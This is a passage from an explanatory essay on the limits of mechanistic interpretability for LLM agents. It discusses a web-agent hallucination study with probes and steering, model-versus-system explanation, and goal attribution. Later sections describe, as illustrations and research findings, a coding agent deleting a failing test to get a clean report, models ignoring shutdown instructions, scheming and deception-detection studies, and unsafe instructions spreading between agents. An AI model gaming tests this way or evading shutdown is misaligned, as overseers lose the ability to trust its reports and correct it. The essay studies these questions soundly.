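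In the post, the author accepts that simplified, coarse-grained models can make robust predictions, citing the biologist Ronald Fisher's argument that most sexually reproducing species should have about equal numbers of male and female offspring. The author adds that such predictions are narrow, and would rather base them on behavior or game theory than on a network's internals. But irreducibility doesn't favor either source of evidence, because if it ruled out every useful shortcut, it would also rule out models based on past behavior.

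Several people made versions of this reply in the comments. One pointed out that nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Another thought the argument would also imply that people can't predict one another, though they do so quite well from goals, habits and knowledge. A third objected that calling behavior irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no question. Chemists' simplified models carry over to new situations far better than ecologists' do, and nobody knows yet which science interpretability will resemble.

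Another commenter questioned whether interpretability is as fine-grained as the post supposes. Engineers already know what a single artificial neuron does, because they designed it. Researchers mostly study features and the paths by which one affects another, much as some neuroscientists study systems in the brain rather than single cells. Unlike brain scientists, they can also read every activation, rerun the same network as often as they like, and change any part of it precisely.

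The author accepted much of this, including the point about human goals, but doubted that researchers could detect an agent's intent to deceive from its internals soon enough to help. Deceptive intent might be simple to describe as behavior and still depend on many small details inside the network, just as an animal's sex drive is easy to observe but depends on many interacting genes. A sign of deception that is reliable in the laboratory might also fail in an untested environment.

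OthelloGPT has a compact internal record of the board, which researchers could read and edit. It is reasonable to worry that a large agent has nothing as compact for an intention to deceive, and much of the practical dispute is about whether it does. This is an empirical question, and no general theorem about irreducible processes will answer it.

### Emergence as a help to explanation

Some critics call emergence a blind spot of interpretability research. They say the field studies circuits one by one, as if understanding each part were enough to understand the whole. They draw an analogy with water, arguing that even someone with a perfect model of its molecules would have to run the whole simulation to predict how it will behave in a new situation. They conclude that researchers should study AI models at several levels and combine what they learn.

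The advice is good, but the comparison doesn't support it well. Engineers use the equations of fluid flow to predict how water will move through a new pipe, without simulating any molecules. Interpretability researchers can also use evidence from several levels. Williams and colleagues think the field has underused behavioral studies, which can show researchers what needs explaining and help them choose between possible mechanisms. For example, a pattern of unusual mistakes may reveal which of two algorithms a network is using.

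For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes explanation practical. "We do not need to use quantum mechanics to build a bridge", they write, because larger-scale properties such as the strength of steel are enough. Without emergence, people could make sense of the world only through its smallest units. Drawing on that work, Berti and colleagues similarly call an ability "most convincingly emergent" when a compressed internal mechanism explains it and has real causal influence. By that standard, step 2 of the original argument is almost exactly backwards.

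Krakauer and colleagues also cite a finding from Anthropic researchers, who could apparently describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even for relatively simple prompts. If no one finds a simpler description, the model's responses to those prompts will be very hard for people to understand. By this standard, they will be hard to understand because they are not emergent.

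## What really limits explaining an agent from its network?

Even a perfect account of an agent's network would not fully explain the agent, because its behavior also depends on things outside the network. A shopping agent, for example, also has a program that runs the network, a file of saved notes and a browser, and it acts on web pages that other people write. A second limit is that interpretability tools so far explain little of what a network does inside a realistic agent.

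### The same weights, a different purchase

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, updates its memory and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, perhaps by loading a new page, and the agent observes the result. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe this loop with equations that simplify to

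hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

aₜ = π(hₜ, θ)

Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, hₜ is the memory (the text in the prompt and any saved notes), aₜ is the action, Eₜ is the state of the environment and θ is the network's weights. The function u updates the agent's memory, π chooses its action and f determines how the environment responds. In this simple version, the weights appear only in the second line.

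Suppose a user asks for a kettle, and the weights make the agent buy the cheapest one in stock unless there is a saved note against it.

| Run | Web page | Saved note | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle A $28, kettle B $34 | None | Buy A |
| 2 | Kettle A sold out, kettle B $34 | None | Buy B |
| 3 | Kettle A $28, kettle B $34 | "Kettle A leaked" | Buy B |

Nobody can tell from the weights alone which kettle the agent will buy, because the weights determine only what it would do with each possible memory. Which memory it has depends on the page and the note. Runs 2 and 3 end in the same purchase for different reasons, so explaining the purchase also requires looking at the page and the note. The runs also keep diverging. If the shop offers a filter with kettle A and a spare lid with kettle B, the agent's next decision in run 1 starts from a page it never sees in run 2.

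Real shopping agents are sensitive to much smaller differences. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected what agents bought, and that this effect differed between models. The agents' choices also shifted when a provider upgraded its model. So changing either the page or the weights alone can change what an agent buys.

Saved notes can matter just as much. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of six agents that could send messages, run commands and schedule tasks. Their identities, memories and routines were stored in text files, which were repeatedly added to their prompts and could change during a run. The agents adapted mainly through changes in these files and the rest of their context, while the weights stayed the same.

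None of this makes an agent's behavior impossible to deduce in principle, as strong emergence would. A person with only the weights lacks most of what is needed, but could calculate every purchase if they also had the program, the starting memory, any random numbers and the pages. A live website also depends on other customers and the shop's staff, but a recording of the pages the agent received is enough, together with those other parts, to derive its actions. Neither the recording nor any fact about the network would explain why kettle A sold out.

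### Models and systems

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of a system. A language model, in their terms, only turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A system is software that uses the model to produce something useful, such as a program that repeatedly picks the most probable token, or an agent with tools and several models. They write that only systems behave, though models may think.

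They define mechanistic interpretability as explaining models, so by their definition it cannot explain a whole agent. But they treat this focus on models as a historical accident, and say that researchers could look for causal mechanisms in systems too. For run 3, a system-level explanation would trace how the saved note got into the prompt, how the prompt led the network to give kettle B a high probability, and how that led to the click in the browser, with only the second step taking place inside the network.

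Model-level explanations will probably fall short when the path from model to behavior is complicated, for instance when a program combines the outputs of several models. A pattern inside the network may also only point to something elsewhere in the system. For example, researchers might find a feature that means roughly "follow the saved note" without learning what the note says.

Their most notable case is a group of agents, which they compare to a flock of birds or a market. Such a group may have emergent properties that the study of single agents doesn't explain well. Najarro and colleagues also report that groups of language models show dynamics that isolated models lack. In the study of six agents, for example, unsafe instructions spread between agents. Nobody would find the spread by examining one agent's network, because the spread consists of messages between agents. But it follows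 from how each agent responds to messages and who can write to whom. Researchers can investigate it by deleting a message or cutting a connection and running the group again.

A group of agents may be easier to study than a single network in one respect, because agents leave plain-language messages, shared files and records of tool use. Najarro and colleagues warn that these traces can be deceptive or incomplete, and recommend checking them against other evidence, including evidence from inside the models.

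### The search box that wasn't there

Explaining a single step of the loop is hard even when researchers have the whole prompt. Aghzal and colleagues studied an easily recognized failure, in which a web agent tries to use a button or search box that the page doesn't offer. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on live websites for up to ten steps per task. At each step, they listed the available actions in the prompt and told the model, in capital letters, not to output any others. They counted any action not on the list as a hallucination. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

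One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a search box that was not on its list, when it could have clicked a link labeled "Shop". Many of the hallucinated elements had names such as Search, Explore or Find. When the researchers translated the network's intermediate states into words, the later layers had converged on these names. Often the Chinese word for "search" appeared first and the English word a few layers later. The model seems to follow a reasonable general strategy without adapting it to the page.

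The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict hallucinations from the network's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On episodes not used in training, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

To test whether this information affects what the model does, they also steered the model by adding a chosen vector to the network's activations as it ran. They took the vector's direction from a probe trained at the point where the model begins to name a page element, and pushed the activations toward the "valid" side. For comparison, they strengthened or weakened particular attention heads and feed-forward layers. (Feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately.)

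| Intervention | Hallucinations corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steering along the probe's direction | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same steering, with the action list in a different format | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Tripling all attention heads in layer 22, halving feed-forward layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, and also tripling all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Tripling the ten heads that a causal test ranked highest, halving three feed-forward layers | 4.4% | 3.5% |

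A hallucination counted as "corrected" if the model now named something on the list, even if the agent was no closer to finding the car. At twice the best strength, steering corrected nothing and broke 97% of the valid actions. The steering percentages seem to be based on about 41 hallucinations, so they are rough estimates.

Even so, the gap between 85% and 9% is too large to be noise. It suggests that the difference between a valid action and a hallucination is present in the network's overall state, but that no small set of components is responsible for it. Amplifying single feed-forward layers produced invalid actions, but many were garbled strings, unlike the sensible-sounding names the model invents on its own.

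The format test weakens the steering result. When the researchers replaced a list in JSON, a common data format, with a numbered list of the same actions, the correction rate fell by 27 percentage points. The probe had apparently learned something about the format as well as hallucination.

The part of the prompt that mattered also varied from case to case. When the researchers scrambled the network's representation of the action list, the model's choice changed only if the list was its sole source for the element's name. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover its name from the record of earlier actions. As in the kettle problem, identical choices had different causes.

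### Weak tools or no mechanism?

These are poor results for present tools. Researchers could predict a failure and often prevent it, but they could not explain how the network produced it. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help, because the features that best separated hallucinations from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

These results are much weaker evidence about what anyone could ever explain. Aghzal and colleagues studied one kind of failure in one fairly small model, using methods developed for short, carefully matched prompts. A cause spread over many components is still a cause, and the steering result shows that the network's internal state makes a large difference to the outcome. The researchers ask for better methods, such as autoencoders trained on records of agents at work, and for benchmarks where the right explanation is known.

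One difficulty is more specific to agents. Researchers tried to create matched pairs of runs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and running the agent again. Only 38% of these changes led to a hallucination. One step later, the agent chose the same action in both runs just 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared only about half their words. After that, swapping activations between the two runs no longer isolates a single difference.

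This makes comparisons over many steps difficult, but researchers can still study any particular step. For example, they can save the exact prompt from step 6, change one sentence in it and run the network again. The divergence also shows how much of the later behavior depended on the first choice.

Researchers can explain a good deal of a model's behavior by changing the prompt, without looking inside the network. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline in which one AI model finds odd behavior in another model's responses, then edits the prompt and measures whether the behavior becomes more or less common. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to cause a coding error. They then had AI models predict the effects of such edits. Predictors that also had tools for reading the target model's activations did no better than those that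 saw only the transcript. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviors were fairly simple, and that activation-reading tools may be more useful for complicated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They still consider it a discouraging sign that the tools didn't help in cases where researchers could check the answer.

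### What goals and beliefs add

Suppose researchers can one day trace every step of arithmetic that led the coding agent from its prompt to deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. A programmer might still ask whether the agent was just trying to get a clean test report, because the answer affects what to expect from it in the future.

The programmer is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting and explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system is really like. The philosopher List (2025) goes further in *Can AI systems have free will?*, arguing that if a system is best explained as an agent with goals, that is evidence that it is one, just as a driving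 licence is evidence that its owner can drive.

List's argument depends on what makes a difference to an action. When a committee member raises an arm to vote yes, their exact brain state is a poor explanation, because many slightly different brain states would also have raised the arm. The intention to vote yes is a better explanation, because the arm would have stayed down without it and would still have gone up with it in other similar circumstances.

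The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. Renaming a variable in the program would change many numbers inside the network, and the agent might well delete the test anyway. Telling the agent that a reviewer will restore any deleted test might stop it from deleting one. If so, citing its goal of getting a clean report is a better answer to the programmer's question than listing activations, even though the activations produced the deletion.

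People also tend to ask why an agent did one thing rather than another, and a description in terms of goals and options already has that form. List wants to show that an AI system could have free will, so he needs the options to be real even if the weights, the prompt and the random numbers together allow only one output. He argues that possibility depends on the level of description. The description "wants a clean report and can edit any file" fits many exact states of the system. Some of these states lead to a deletion and others to a repair, so both are possible at that level.

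He also sets a limit on such talk. A chess computer that always picks the move with the highest score can be described as wanting to win, but the scoring rule explains its moves just as well and is arguably simpler. The same goes for a thermostat. By this standard, there is no need to say that the small network that adds modulo 113 wants the right answer.

### When is talk of goals justified?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers often talk about goals without good grounds. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes studies of scheming, in which AI systems supposedly pursue unwanted goals in secret. It compares these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts seemed successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers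 had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

They argue that simpler explanations often remain. A model instructed both to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself down will sometimes ignore the shutdown, but this may result from the conflict between the instructions rather than from self-preservation. A model told to recommend one dessert and informed that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that sinister. They also compare a language model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't reveal a wish to hurt people or predict what the actor will do offstage.

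The comparison with actors is hard to dismiss because it puts in doubt the predictions that make talk of goals useful. If the coding agent deletes tests only when a scenario pushes it to, the goal people attribute to it won't predict what it does in an ordinary project.

*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, answers this kind of criticism. It defends talk of goals as a useful abstraction because working out an agent's goal from the first half of a run makes the second half much easier to predict. It makes no claim about humanlike mental states, and it concedes that it is often hard to tell whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment. This defense is reasonable for predictions within a run, but to meet the objection about actors, the same goal would also have to predict behavior in different scenarios.

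Several explanations may fit the same successful predictions. The coding agent may have wanted a clean report by any means, or it may have wanted a working program and thought the test was out of date. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different attributions of beliefs can make identical predictions in the situations people care about, and that there may be no fact about which one is right. An experiment could help here. If the prompt states that the test is correct, an agent that wants a working program should repair the program, while an agent that wants a clean report should look for another trick. Karvonen and colleagues observe that claims about what a model believed often imply a prediction like this. Hearing that a model considered a bypass legitimate is reassuring only because it suggests that the model would not have used the bypass otherwise.

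Researchers can also look for goals and plans inside the network, which connects the two levels of explanation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed the activations of an agent moving around a grid. Before the agent reasoned in text, its activations held information about the wider layout and longer plans. Afterwards, the information they held was more about the next move.

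Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, went further by transplanting a goal. They had a 32-billion-parameter coding model write programs in two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes. The output of 122 attention heads indicated the next step before the model began to write it. Three tokens ahead, a description generated from that output matched the coming step about 90% of the time, though the language model used to judge matches accepted partial ones. When the researchers inserted the same output while the model was writing in another programming language, it usually carried out the same step in that language. The goal that people could attribute to the model by watching its behavior therefore corresponded to something in the network that caused the behavior and did not depend on the exact wording.

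But the network didn't seem to retain the goal. In a transformer, passing information to a later token uses up a layer, and the goal became readable only around layer 40 of 64. The model could therefore have passed it along for about 24 tokens at most, yet traces of the goal lasted for more than 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly retrieves the task from its prompt and compares it with the code written so far. To test this, they changed what a larger set of 250 heads retrieved from the task description as the model ran. The model then switched to the other task's next step about 94% of the time.

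Some philosophers would not call stored text an agent's goal, because they think an agent has to keep a single intention active until it acts on it. Others think an agent can look up its goals when it needs them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on many accounts of belief and desire, agents that store their beliefs and desires as English sentences really have them. Whichever view is right, part of what people would call the agent's goal is text in a prompt or memory file, and anyone who can edit that text can change the goal without changing the weights.
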